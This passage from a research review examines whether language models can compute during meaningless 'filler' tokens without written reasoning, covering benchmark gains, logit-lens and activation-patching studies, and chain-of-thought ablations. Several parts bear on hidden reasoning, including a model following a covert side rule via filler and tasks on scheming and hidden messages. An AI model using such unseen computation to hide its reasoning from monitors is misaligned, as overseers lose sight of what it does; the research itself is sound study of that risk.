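| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 → 12.6 (+0.2) | 31.5 → 35.8 (+4.3) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 → 22.8 (−0.6) | 92.0 → 95.1 (+3.1) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 → 16.0 (−2.9) | 99.3 → 99.2 (−0.1) |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 (+1.5) | 42.2 → 39.2 (−3.0) |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 (−1.3) | 69.6 → 69.2 (−0.4) |

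No open-weight model improved by more than 1.5 points on arithmetic, but four gained between 3 and 7 points on multiplication. Kimi K2.5 gained nothing on arithmetic here but about 15 points on Brauer and colleagues' equations. A null result on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot use filler on another.

Filler can also help a model do a calculation that the user did not ask for. Baherwani and colleagues used the system prompt to tell Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" whenever the product of the two numbers was odd. It did this for 33.5% of odd products without filler and 44.5% with filler, while its accuracy on the other multiplications stayed about the same. Filler brought no significant gain with two harder rules, about remainders after division by 3 and by 7.

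Attempts to teach a model to use filler have been less successful. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B to imitate Opus 4.5's replies with filler, and in a separate experiment used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers after filler. Both kinds of training improved accuracy, but by just as much when the model answered without filler. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 73.2% of 10,000 multiplications without filler and 73.6% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. It is not known how Claude and Gemini models acquired the ability to use filler.

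### GPT-6 Astra

The September 2026 blog post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* includes a filler test of Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models. The system prompt told the model to recall the answer immediately and put it first in the reply. Astra used no hidden reasoning tokens in any of about 71,000 responses. The filler was counting tokens after the question, and scores were corrected for chance, so guessing would score zero.

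On competition mathematics, where its baseline was 77.1%, the model gained 2.1 points with 10 counting tokens, 6.5 with 50, 9.5 with 100, 12.4 with 500 and 11.6 with 1,000. On a task about computing hash functions, which turn text into a short code, it gained about 4 points from a baseline of 20.4%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it gained 3.7 points with 500 tokens, but the gains at most other lengths were too small to distinguish from chance.

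Astra already scored at least 99% without filler on three more tasks, which left little room for a gain. These tasks tested causal reasoning, chains of look-ups and what characters in a story believe. Its score on decoding hidden messages rose by about half a point with filler. A test on detecting poisoned training data had only 36 questions, too few to reveal a moderate effect.

Filler made Astra worse on one task, a test of strategic scheming with numerical answers. From a baseline of 92.5%, its score fell by 14.2 points with 10 counting tokens, 12.3 with 50 and 10.4 with 100. With 500 tokens the drop was 3.8 points, which could be chance. The loss shrank as the filler got longer, whereas it should have grown if filler were crowding out useful information, so a conditioning effect seems more likely. The filler runs also included an extra sentence in the system prompt, so the counting tokens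 themselves may not have caused the loss.

### Computation or a prompt cue?

The benefit of filler seems to come from the filler itself rather than from the prompt's description of it. A prompt that promises "extra space to process the problem" could make a model answer more carefully even if nothing useful happens at the filler positions, so Greenblatt tested the promise and the filler separately with Opus 4.5 on the competition problems. Accuracy was 45.2% at baseline, 45.8% when the prompt promised filler but supplied none, and 50.4% when it supplied filler without mentioning it. When the prompt called the filler numbers "distractor tokens", accuracy was 51.1%, the same as with the original wording. Baherwani and colleagues also found that removing the mention of filler made almost no difference on multiplication.

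Changing the position of the filler is a stronger test. A general cue to be careful could work before or after the question, but filler before the question cannot attend to it and so cannot compute anything about it. On multiplication, repeating the word "pause" after the question raised Opus 4.5's score by 8.9 points, while repeating it before the question raised the score by 1.6. On arithmetic, filler after the question added 6.7 points, while filler before it lowered accuracy by 1.6. Brauer and colleagues also found no gain from filler before the question. These results support the idea that the model uses the filler positions to process the question, although a cue could also be more effective close to the answer.

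The gradual growth with length supports the same conclusion. Astra's gain on competition mathematics kept rising up to 500 counting tokens, although ten would have been enough to signal that the prompt contained filler. But a longer row might be a stronger signal, so this evidence is not conclusive on its own.

The choice of filler mattered in one test but not in the other. On Greenblatt's competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 50% with dots and 51% with lorem ipsum, a meaningless Latin-like text. On one-fact questions, DeepSeek V3 did about equally well with dots, ordered numbers and ordered letters, but scrambling the numbers or letters lowered its score by about 10 points. Scrambled filler provides just as many extra positions, so positions can't be all that matters, and the scrambled text must interfere in some other way.

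Baherwani and colleagues ran the largest comparison of filler types, testing 17 of them on Qwen3-235B with multiplication problems. The types included animal names, US states, prime numbers and random characters. Their ranking depended on whether the prompt contained solved examples, and the types that worked best without examples tended to do worst with them. Random numbers and the digits of pi were among the most harmful types without examples but among the most helpful with ten.

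In one set of these runs, 13 of the 17 filler types lowered accuracy without examples, with an average loss of 1.8 points. With ten examples, all 17 raised it, by an average of 2.1 points. Without examples, a model may treat a string of digits as part of a multiplication problem, while ten examples could show that the string is irrelevant to the answer. This would explain why examples help, but not why the ranking reverses. With ten examples, scores also varied little between types, with a standard deviation of about one point or less at most filler lengths, so the change from harm to benefit is better supported than the exact ranking.

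The reversal shows that the number of positions is not the only thing that matters, but it doesn't show that filler is merely a cue, because a model may need the right context before it can use the positions for computation. But in a separate experiment, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question. In a zero-shot multiplication test, counting filler raised Qwen3-235B from 57.3% to 60.9% without the block and to 60.7% with it. With the block, the model could not have used the filler positions to process the two numbers, so this small gain must have another cause, such as a change in where the answer position directs its attention.

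The filler's meaning may also matter when it resembles preparation for an answer. In *Score × Decoder* (2026), which ranks answers by a model's own verdicts, a countdown before the verdict helped a base model (one not trained as an assistant). The benefit peaked at about 40 to 50 tokens. Rows of dots did not improve the rankings, so the extra positions alone did not help here.

### Format failures and selection effects

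Filler can change a score by changing how a model replies, even if its ability to solve the problem stays the same. Qwen3.5-397B shows this most clearly. When Baherwani and colleagues ran their own copy of the model, it solved 90.6% of the multiplications with ten examples and no filler. Adding animal names, fruit names or the words of the NATO alphabet lowered the score to almost zero, as the model began writing very long replies instead of short answers. Mixing just 25% animal names into a sequence of Fibonacci numbers was enough to cause this, whereas Fibonacci numbers alone raised accuracy by 1.5 points.

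Multiplication scores fell so far because the animal names changed the kind of text the model produced, which is a conditioning effect. The same effect could in principle raise a score, if a model often breaks the required format without filler and the filler happens to correct this. Researchers therefore need to check how often replies follow the format with and without filler.

The results can also be skewed when a model ignores the instruction not to reason. Baherwani and colleagues discarded replies that contained a chain of thought. But models were more likely to reason on hard problems, so the remaining answers came disproportionately from easy ones. Suppose a model can immediately and correctly answer the easiest 100 of 1,000 problems, but reasons in words about the other 900. If only the 100 immediate answers are counted, the score will be high whether or not filler helps.

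Claude Opus 4.6's 30-point gain on arithmetic is unreliable because its scores with and without filler probably come from problems of different difficulty. When asked to write counting filler, the model reasoned in words in about 90% of its replies. Judging by the standard errors that Baherwani and colleagues report, its 91.7% score with filler is based on about 80 of the 1,000 problems, and its 61.7% baseline on about 410. In another setup, the model reasoned in 68% of replies, and its accuracy on the rest was only 80.8%.

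The researchers could measure the distortion in Opus 4.5 because it accepts a prefilled reply. When it could reason in words, it did so in 61% of replies and scored 67.4% on the others. When they prefilled the start of the answer, it reasoned in fewer than 1% of replies and scored 57% to 58%. Selection alone had therefore added about 10 points to the first score. Opus 4.6 may well benefit from filler on arithmetic, but the researchers cannot tell from this test by how much.

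Its gain of 7.1 points on multiplication is more credible, because the standard errors there are consistent with a score based on all 1,000 problems. GPT-5.2's gain of 3 points on arithmetic is less credible, because the score with filler appears to be based on only about half of the problems. Astra doesn't accept a prefilled reply either, but this problem should not affect its results, because it used no hidden reasoning in any run.

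### How filler compares with written reasoning

For most models, filler improves answers much less than written reasoning does. On Greenblatt's competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% with an immediate answer, 51.0% with filler and 90.6% with up to 12,000 reasoning tokens, so filler gave about an eighth of the gain from reasoning. The difference in length does not explain the gap, because Opus 4.5 scored only 50.2% when the filler was a count to 3,000, which takes several thousand tokens.

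Greenblatt also estimated how long a problem can take a strong high-school competitor before the model's accuracy falls to 50%. Repeating the problem in the prompt increased this time by a factor of about 1.3, for example from three minutes to four, for models that could use the repetition. Filler gave the strongest models about the same increase. Baherwani and colleagues describe the gains in their tests as small compared with those from an explicit chain of thought.

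Filler can come much closer to matching the benefit of written reasoning when the work divides into independent parts and the model has learned to use filler. In the disguised-number task that Pfau and colleagues designed, it provided about 90% of the benefit of a chain of thought. Filler can also remove many of the remaining errors of a model that already does well without reasoning. With 500 counting tokens, Astra's error rate on competition mathematics fell from 22.9% to 10.5%, which is more than half the improvement that perfect written reasoning could have produced.

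## What happens inside the model at filler positions

Accuracy scores show that filler can help a model, but not what the model does with it. If a model's weights are public, researchers can record its activations at the filler positions and change them while it runs. Brauer and colleagues did this with DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and found intermediate results at the filler positions that affect the answer. Baherwani and colleagues examined Qwen3-235B, which filler sometimes helps even when the filler positions have no access to the question.

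### From the question to the filler to the answer

The simplest thing to measure is how a position's attention is divided among the parts of the prompt. In each layer, the position's attention weights on itself and earlier positions add up to 100%. Brauer and colleagues measured these shares in DeepSeek V3 on questions that add a number to one fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. The position that produces the answer gave 70–90% of its attention to the system prompt and the solved examples, with or without filler.

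Without filler, the share of the answer position's attention going to the question peaked at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, that share fell to 3–4% in the same layer, while 13% went to the filler when there were 10 dots and 18% when there were 100. In the middle layers, 5–12% of the filler positions' attention went to the question, and about 20% of the later positions' attention went to earlier filler. Information can therefore pass from the question to the filler and then to the answer, and this indirect route largely replaces the direct one.

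In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) studied attention in smaller models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They found that filler positions sometimes attended to the question or the answer options, and took this as a sign of useful computation. But an attention weight shows only how much one position draws from another, not what information it draws or whether the answer depends on it. Researchers have long disputed how much attention can explain, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

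### Where the two numbers become readable

The logit lens translates a vector from inside the network into tokens. Normally, the model converts only the top layer's vector into scores for the vocabulary. It rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding, which has one row for each token. The logit lens does the same to a vector from a lower layer, as if that layer were the last. If "74" scores higher than any other number, the vector encodes something that the model's output step would turn into 74.

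Suppose the question is "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The model has to recall 74 and 6 and add them to get 80. Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 on 1,000 questions of this kind, each followed by the label "Filler:" and 10 dots, and it answered 244 correctly. For those 244, they counted how often the lens showed the right number at each layer and position. The table gives the layer and position where the lens showed each value most often.

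| Value | In the example | Most readable at | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 74 | The "Filler:" label, layer 50 | 78.7% |
| Second number | 6 | One of the dots, layer 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | 80 | The answer position, layer 59 | 88.5% |

The order fits the structure of the network, in which only layers above the one that produces a result can use it. However, a number may become readable some layers after the model has found it, and the lens is unreliable in early layers. The sum was clearest at the answer position, so on this task the model seems to use the filler more for recalling the two numbers than for adding them. Without filler, the sum was also clear at the answer position, but the two numbers were only weakly readable and did not appear in separate places.

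The result does not depend much on the choice of lens. Brauer and colleagues repeated the measurement with a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change in a vector would affect later layers. They found all three values at the same places, with success rates within about two percentage points of the earlier ones. They had compressed the model to fit it into memory, but a less compressed copy gave similar readings, although the second number peaked four positions later.

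*Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) describes an earlier logit-lens study of a much smaller transformer, trained to use filler on a problem about three numbers that sum to zero. The hidden steps were readable among the runner-up tokens at the filler positions.

When a model answered an element question wrongly, the readings usually still contained both correct atomic numbers. Brauer and colleagues pooled the readings from all filler positions and the upper half of the layers, then ranked the numbers by total score. In DeepSeek V3, the two atomic numbers ranked first and second in 55% of wrong answers, compared with 34% of correct ones. The correct sum was in the top two in only 2% of wrong answers, compared with 22% of correct ones. The atomic numbers ranked higher in wrong answers because the sum was rarely there to take one of the top two places. Kimi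 K2 showed the same pattern.

The missing sum is weak evidence on its own, because the last layers tend to encode whatever the model is about to answer. The presence of both numbers is more informative, because it means the model often recalled 74 and 6 and then failed to add them. On questions about a letter in a capital city's name, some errors seem to arise earlier, probably because the model never recalled the city. The name was among the top two candidates in 48% of DeepSeek V3's wrong answers and 58% of its correct ones.

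### Recovering the hidden steps without knowing them

These measurements require knowing which numbers to look for. Brauer and colleagues also built a procedure that starts only from the activations:

1. Apply the logit lens at every filler position in layers 30 to 60.
2. Subtract each token's average score across all questions, which removes tokens that always score highly, such as formatting.
3. Add up the remaining scores over all positions and layers, and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
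4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask which numbers or names the first model was working with. The judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

The table shows how often the procedure recovered the hidden values when the model answered correctly. The third column counts cases where the values were among the top two tokens of the right kind. The last column counts cases where they were among the first two guesses of the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For sums of two facts, a case counted only if both numbers were present.

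| Task | Model | Without a judge | With a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 94% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 82% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 74% | 90% |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 93% |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 62% | 90% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% |

To check whether the judge was just guessing typical answers, Brauer and colleagues gave it lists from the wrong questions. Its success rate fell to about 1% or less on the tasks with facts and names. For sums of two facts, they then removed everything but the numbers from the right list, and the judge's success rate with DeepSeek V3 fell from 82% to 36%, about the same as without a judge. The judge therefore needed words such as the names of elements to tell which numbers belonged to the question.

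Another control kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones. The judge still named both correct numbers in 39% of cases for DeepSeek V3 and 28% for Kimi K2. It must have supplied these numbers itself, presumably by looking up the elements named in the list. The 82% therefore measures what a capable reader can infer from the activations, which is somewhat more than can be read from them directly.

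The same approach worked on Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, with its written reasoning switched off. In 81% of its correct answers, the two atomic numbers were the top two entries in the list, a measurement that didn't require a judge. But the intermediate results in all of these tasks are single numbers or names, and the judge was told which of these to look for. A result that no word in the vocabulary expresses might not appear in the list.

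### Does the model use what researchers can read?

A number can be readable in a vector without affecting the answer, because later layers may not use it or the model may take the same number from somewhere else. Barez and colleagues therefore treat the logit lens as evidence only of what researchers can decode from a vector. Failing to decode a number also doesn't prove that the model isn't using it. In the systems of equations, the number that the calculation starts from was among the top five at the filler positions in only 22% of correct answers. The model needs that number, but it can get it from the question.

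To find out what a model uses, researchers change its activations and observe the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some activations in one run with those saved from a run on a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the vector at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the inserted vector carried enough information to change the city.

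A KV-cache transplant does this with the keys and values in the KV cache. Brauer and colleagues tested it on DeepSeek V3 using 500 pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts. For example, one question might be about Mozart's age at death plus 93 (35 + 93 = 128), and the other, the donor, about Kierkegaard's age at death plus 93 (42 + 93 = 135). The model reads the Mozart question, but the keys and values at its filler positions, and only there, are replaced in every layer with those from the Kierkegaard question.

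With 100 dots, the transplant moved the donor's answer from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's possible next tokens. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of all pairs, and in 22% of pairs where it had originally answered the donor question correctly and the other question incorrectly. The original question may limit how often the model switches answers, because the model can still read it directly.

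The transplant also raised the donor's answer from rank 236 to rank 15 on systems of equations, where the model has to calculate the intermediate value instead of recalling it. The model changed its answer in 35% of pairs but gave the donor's answer in only 6%, so the transplant disrupted the calculation more often than it made the model produce the donor's answer.

Brauer and colleagues tested more precisely whether the positions identified by the logit lens affect the answer. They paired element questions that differed in one element, such as tungsten plus carbon and gold plus carbon, with 50 dots after each. When the first element differed, replacing all 53 positions in the filler region with those from the other question, the donor, moved the donor's answer up by 70 places. Replacing only the 12 positions where the lens had often found the first number moved it up by 65. Replacing the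 other 41 moved it up by only 12 and never caused a full swap. For the second number, replacing 16 positions moved the donor's answer up by 49 places, compared with 58 for the whole region. The numbers are therefore readable mostly at the positions that influence the answer.

### Filler compared with written steps

Brauer and colleagues also used the logit lens to compare filler with a written chain of thought. They tested DeepSeek V3 on 500 systems of equations in each of three conditions: answering immediately, answering after 25 dots, and answering after written steps. The steps followed a fixed format so that each one came at the same place in every reply.

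When the model answers immediately, the intermediate values and the result appear at the answer position, with earlier ones in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With dots, they appear in the same layer order but are spread across the filler positions. With written steps, each value appears just before the model writes it. With filler, the model thus seems to spread its ordinary single-pass computation over more positions, which fits the theory that blank tokens allow more parallel computation but add few if any sequential steps.

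The comparison is only visual and covers a single task, and Brauer and colleagues do not claim that the model follows different algorithms in the two cases. Averaging over 500 problems could also make the computation look more spread out than it is, if the model uses different dots for different problems.

### Mixed evidence from Qwen3-235B

Baherwani and colleagues had Qwen3-235B read short pieces of code and count the variables that receive a value. About 100 tokens of animal names improved its accuracy considerably, while Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. When they mixed the two, animal names followed by Fibonacci numbers kept most of the benefit, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone.

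They then patched activations from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, at all filler positions and one layer at a time. The table shows the percentage of the accuracy gap between the two fillers that the patch closed. A value above 100% means the patched run was more accurate than the run with animal names.

| Layer | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
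| Gap closed | 95% | 93% | 111% | 114% | 79% | 54% | 40% | −13% | −7% | −6% |

Patching up to layer 30 closed more than 90% of the gap, but this doesn't mean that the useful computation happens in those layers. The vectors at layer 0 encode little more than which tokens are present, so replacing them is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names and letting the rest of the network run. The decline in later layers is more informative, because it suggests that by about layer 70 the answer position has already received the information it uses from the filler. Patching a single position made no meaningful difference, so the benefit depends on many positions together.

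Results from linear probes support this reading. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from weighted sums of a model's activations. Baherwani and colleagues trained probes to predict the correct count from the average of the vectors at all filler positions. At layer 0, the probes were right 20% of the time, which is chance. At layer 75, they were right 70% of the time with animal names and 55% with Fibonacci numbers. Patching the layer 0 vectors therefore closed 95% of the gap even though the probes could not predict the answer from them. As Baherwani and colleagues point out, early activations may steer later computation without containing any of its results.

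A successful probe shows that information is available, not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes this distinction as well established. A probe may also detect something other than its intended target. According to *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe that seems to detect a word's grammatical category may only be recognising the word. Longer pieces of code probably contain more variables, so a probe could beat chance here by detecting length. Researchers often keep probes simple because a more powerful one might work out a property that the network never uses. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses this risk.

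Attention masking tests the role of the filler more directly by preventing one group of positions from attending to another. In the multiplication test without solved examples, counting filler helped Qwen3-235B almost as much when the filler positions could not attend to the question or anything else before the filler.

The masked filler vectors are the same whether the question is 1234 × 5678 or 4321 × 8765. The answer position can still attend to them, but they contain no information about the two numbers, so this gain cannot come from the model working on the question at the filler positions.

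In separate runs, Baherwani and colleagues blocked only the filler's attention to the question. With counting filler and no solved examples, accuracy was 42.1% without filler, 50.4% with normal filler and 49.5% with blocked filler. With random numbers as filler and ten solved examples, the figures were 63.9%, 67.0% and 67.5%. Accuracy fell from 50.8% to 48.1% when the counting tokens could not attend to one another. The computation at one counting token may therefore use results from others, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

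Filler vectors that are the same for every question can still change the answer, because attention weights must add up to 100%. If filler takes 10% of the attention at some position, everything else gets 90% of what it had before. The result of the attention step is then 0.9 times its old value plus a fixed contribution from the filler. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* that such shifts explain why rows of slashes before a question improved mathematics scores in six models. The gains on one test, MATH-500, ranged from 0.3 to 2.6 points.

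In Shi and colleagues' analysis, the shift leaves fewer values close to zero in the first layer's feed-forward step. They then moved near-zero values away from zero directly, without adding any tokens, and got similar improvements. At least some of the benefit of meaningless text may therefore come from a change in how the network processes the rest of the prompt.

This cannot be the whole explanation for DeepSeek V3. A contribution that is the same for every question could not carry Kierkegaard's age into a question about Mozart, and filler before the question did not help that model. The transplants show that the answer depends on what the filler positions contain, but they do not show how much of the accuracy gain comes from that content. The model might have used the same facts equally well by reading the question directly. Masking the question from the filler could help settle this,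 because the gain should disappear if the intermediate results are responsible for it. Brauer and colleagues did not try this on DeepSeek V3.

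## Whether the content of written reasoning carries the gain

Filler tests keep the extra token positions but remove the content. Researchers can also keep the reasoning text but damage its meaning by making the steps invalid, scrambling their order or taking them from another problem. They have done this to worked examples in a prompt, to finished chains of thought that a model reads before answering, and to training data. Damaged examples in a prompt do limited harm because the model usually still writes sound steps of its own. When the model's own steps become irrelevant or random, the gain usually disappears, although small models trained to solve mazes are an exception.

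### The first ablations

An ablation removes one part of a method to find out what that part contributes. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran three on the worked examples in their prompts. In the first, each example showed only an equation before the answer. In the second, each showed a row of dots as long as the equation. In the third, the reasoning came after the answer.

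The table gives accuracy in per cent for LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. GSM8K, SVAMP and MAWPS are sets of arithmetic word problems. In "Sports", the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and in "Last letters" it joins the last letters of two names.

| Text before the answer | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS | Sports | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 29.5 | 43.2 | 59.5 | 5.8 |
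| Equation only | 5.4 | 35.1 | 50.1 | – | – |
| Dots | 6.4 | 28.0 | 41.3 | 61.6 | 7.2 |
| None (reasoning after the answer) | 6.1 | 30.7 | 43.6 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| Chain of thought | 14.3 | 36.7 | 57.9 | 85.8 | 77.5 |

The dots had almost no effect, in line with the filler tests of 2023. Reasoning after the answer helped little or not at all, even though the worked examples contained the same steps. The model had to write its own steps before answering to get most of the gain, so that gain cannot be explained by the style of the examples or any knowledge they help the model recall.

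Equations provided most of the gain on SVAMP, about half of it on MAWPS and none on GSM8K, where the problems are harder to translate into a formula. In one problem, a player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a game and 25% more in the next 20. With only an equation, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, which multiplies the minutes instead of the points and also gets the arithmetic wrong. With a full chain of thought, it calculated 4 × 1.25 = 5 for the second period, then gave the correct total of 9.

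The exact wording of the examples mattered less. Three people each wrote a version, and accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 14.3% to 17.6%. A deliberately terse version scored 11.1%, well above the 6.5% without reasoning.

### Invalid examples, valid steps

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) kept the reasoning in the examples but made it illogical. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The normal solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one calculates that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 10 to 35, and subtracts an unexplained 6, which also gives 39.

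On 800 GSM8K problems, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 15.4% without reasoning, 48.5% with examples of valid reasoning and 39.5% with examples of invalid reasoning. The invalid examples preserved 81% of the accuracy reached with valid ones, but only 73% of the gain over no reasoning.

However, the model did not imitate the bad logic in the examples. When it answered correctly, its own steps were almost always valid. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned to solve such problems in training, and that the examples mainly showed it what kind of text to write. The experiment therefore shows that the model needs to learn little from the examples, but it does not show that a model can write nonsense and still benefit.

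Two other changes to the examples lowered accuracy much more. It fell to 23.1% when Wang and colleagues scrambled the order of the numbers and the phrases, and to 11.0% when they replaced both with material from unrelated problems. The second score is lower than with no reasoning at all. They inspected 20 of the model's replies in that condition, and 15 contained irrelevant reasoning, often about recurring subjects such as cats and dogs, so here the bad examples did spoil the model's own text.

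*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes a similar test on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult tasks. Examples with invalid logic worked almost as well as valid ones, and better than examples with only answers. Models with more relevant training depend even less on the examples. None of the changes Wang and colleagues made had a significant effect on Flan-PaLM, a Google model already trained on chains of thought for both kinds of task in their study.

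### Shuffling a finished chain of thought

Another test damages the reasoning text that the model reads just before it answers, rather than the examples. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, had one model write a chain of thought, placed it in the context of a second model as if that model had written it, and asked the second model for the answer. They used eight pairings of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, some of which paired a model with itself. They tested each pairing on three multiple-choice datasets, with 1,500 questions per condition, and then on two sets of open-ended mathematics problems.

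They shuffled the text at several scales. Shuffling single words might turn "One hundred days are 14 weeks and 2 days" into "weeks 2 One are days 14 hundred and days". Shuffling blocks of three words might turn it into "and 2 days One hundred days are 14 weeks", which keeps the 2 next to "days". Shuffling sentences changed their order but left each one intact.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for one pairing. MMLU-Pro has exam questions from many subjects, MedQA has medical exam questions, and MATH-Hard has difficult competition problems without answer options.

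| Reasoning in the context | MMLU-Pro | MedQA | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 74.1 | 12.0 |
| Words shuffled | 66.3 | 83.6 | 33.3 |
| Three-word blocks shuffled | 75.9 | 86.6 | 57.8 |
| Sentences shuffled | 79.2 | 87.5 | 68.8 |
| Original text | 79.7 | 87.7 | 70.7 |

The order of the sentences made little difference. Completely jumbled words still provided 70% of the gain on MedQA and 55% on MMLU-Pro, but only 36% on MATH-Hard. Some pairings also needed longer blocks for mathematics. Wang and Wei suggest that quantities, operators and intermediate expressions have to appear together in mathematical text.

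Under their explanation, which they call local co-occurrence activation, a finished chain of thought helps mainly through the words it contains and which words are adjacent, and much less through the progress of the argument. Activation patching supports this. They took activations from a run with three-word blocks and put them into a run with shuffled words. Patching layers 4 to 12 recovered most of the difference in how strongly the model favoured the right answer. Patching the second and third words of each block helped more than patching the first, as expected if each word's vector gains from the words just before it.

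Wang and Wei also tested simpler explanations on the multiple-choice questions:

- The model might copy a sentence such as "Therefore the answer is C". Removing all such sentences made no measurable difference on MMLU-Pro or MedQA and cost about half a point on LogiQA, a set of logic questions.
- It might choose whichever option shares the most words with the reasoning. When they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, accuracy fell, but the model chose that wrong option only 6–8% of the time.
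- Any text on the subject might help. Wikipedia passages of similar length and topic brought almost no gain.

The Wikipedia result is good evidence that content matters, because those passages supplied extra positions and related vocabulary but no work on the question. The experiment cannot show whether the order of the steps mattered while the first model was writing them. Wang and Wei shuffled the text after that model had done the work and written down the results, so a jumbled solution to the weekday problem still contains the "2" that the next step uses. They limit their conclusion to reading a finished chain of thought.

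The same limit applies to *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), which reports similar tests on reasoning models. Shuffling the lines of a chain of thought barely lowered accuracy. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-V3.1 still scored 89.67% with all the words scrambled, OLMo-3.1-32B scored 77.67% and GPT-OSS-120B scored 62.21%. All three scored much higher than they did without the reasoning. A model probably could not follow a competition proof in that state, but it could probably often pick out the answer, because AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000 and a long chain of thought may repeat its result several times.

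### Stated answers and wrong steps

When the text ends with the answer, the results of such experiments can mostly reflect models copying that answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this with written solutions to GSM8K problems, each of which states the answer in its last line. Garcia corrupted the steps by swapping plus and minus signs, raising numbers by one and making similar changes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after models read each version.

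| Steps | Last line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Right | 95 | 99 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 35 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 5 |

These small models relied far more on the last line than on the steps. Larger models followed a wrong last line less often. When the steps were correct but the last line was wrong, Qwen 2.5-7B never gave the correct answer, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) gave it 39% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B gave it 94% of the time.

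This matters for any experiment that corrupts different parts of a chain of thought to find out which steps count. Corrupting the last third of the solutions lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points when the answer line was in place, but the same kind of corruption lowered it by only 4 points when the line was removed. The late steps had seemed crucial because they included the answer. Garcia's figures for some other models are harder to interpret because the sentence that replaced the answer line itself disrupted their replies, lowering Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy from 61% to 27% before any corruption.

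Garcia also wrote 60 problems whose solutions never restate the answer. The early steps assign quantities to named variables, and the later steps calculate with them. Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, solved 23% of these problems from the question alone and 80% with an intact solution. Corrupting the first third of the solution lowered its accuracy to 3%, while corrupting the last third lowered it only to 70%.

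The score of 3% is far below the 23% for no solution. If the model had ignored the text, its accuracy would have stayed near 23%, so it must have used the wrong values. Wrong steps can therefore lead a model to a wrong answer, while irrelevant steps are easier to ignore. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), adding superfluous steps had almost no effect on most models, although Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral, lost 6%.

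If accuracy survives a corrupted step, the model may also have read the step and repaired it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the example of a solution in which someone with 5 apples buys 3 more, and the researchers change the 3 to a 7. The model may ignore the change and continue with 8 apples, or point out the mistake and correct it, and either way it reaches the right answer. It gets the wrong answer only if it carries on with 12.

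### Training on the search for a different maze

The strongest evidence that content may not matter comes from models that learned to write irrelevant text. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Most of the models learned to write a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, before giving the path. A* assigns each cell two numbers, its distance from the start and an estimate of the distance left, and repeatedly explores from the cell with the lowest sum. The trace records each cell A* considers and both its numbers.

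A* follows exact rules, so a program can check every line of such a trace, which is hardly possible with reasoning in ordinary English. For one group of models, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces among the 500,000 training problems, so that each maze kept its own correct path but had the search trace from a different maze.

The table gives the percentage of valid paths. One set of models was trained on mazes without loops and the other on mazes with randomly placed walls. Both sets were also tested on cave-like mazes, which were not in the training data of either.

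| Trace in training | No loops: same type | No loops: caves | Random walls: same type | Random walls: caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 0.1 | – | – |
| From the same maze | 79.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 | 62.1 |
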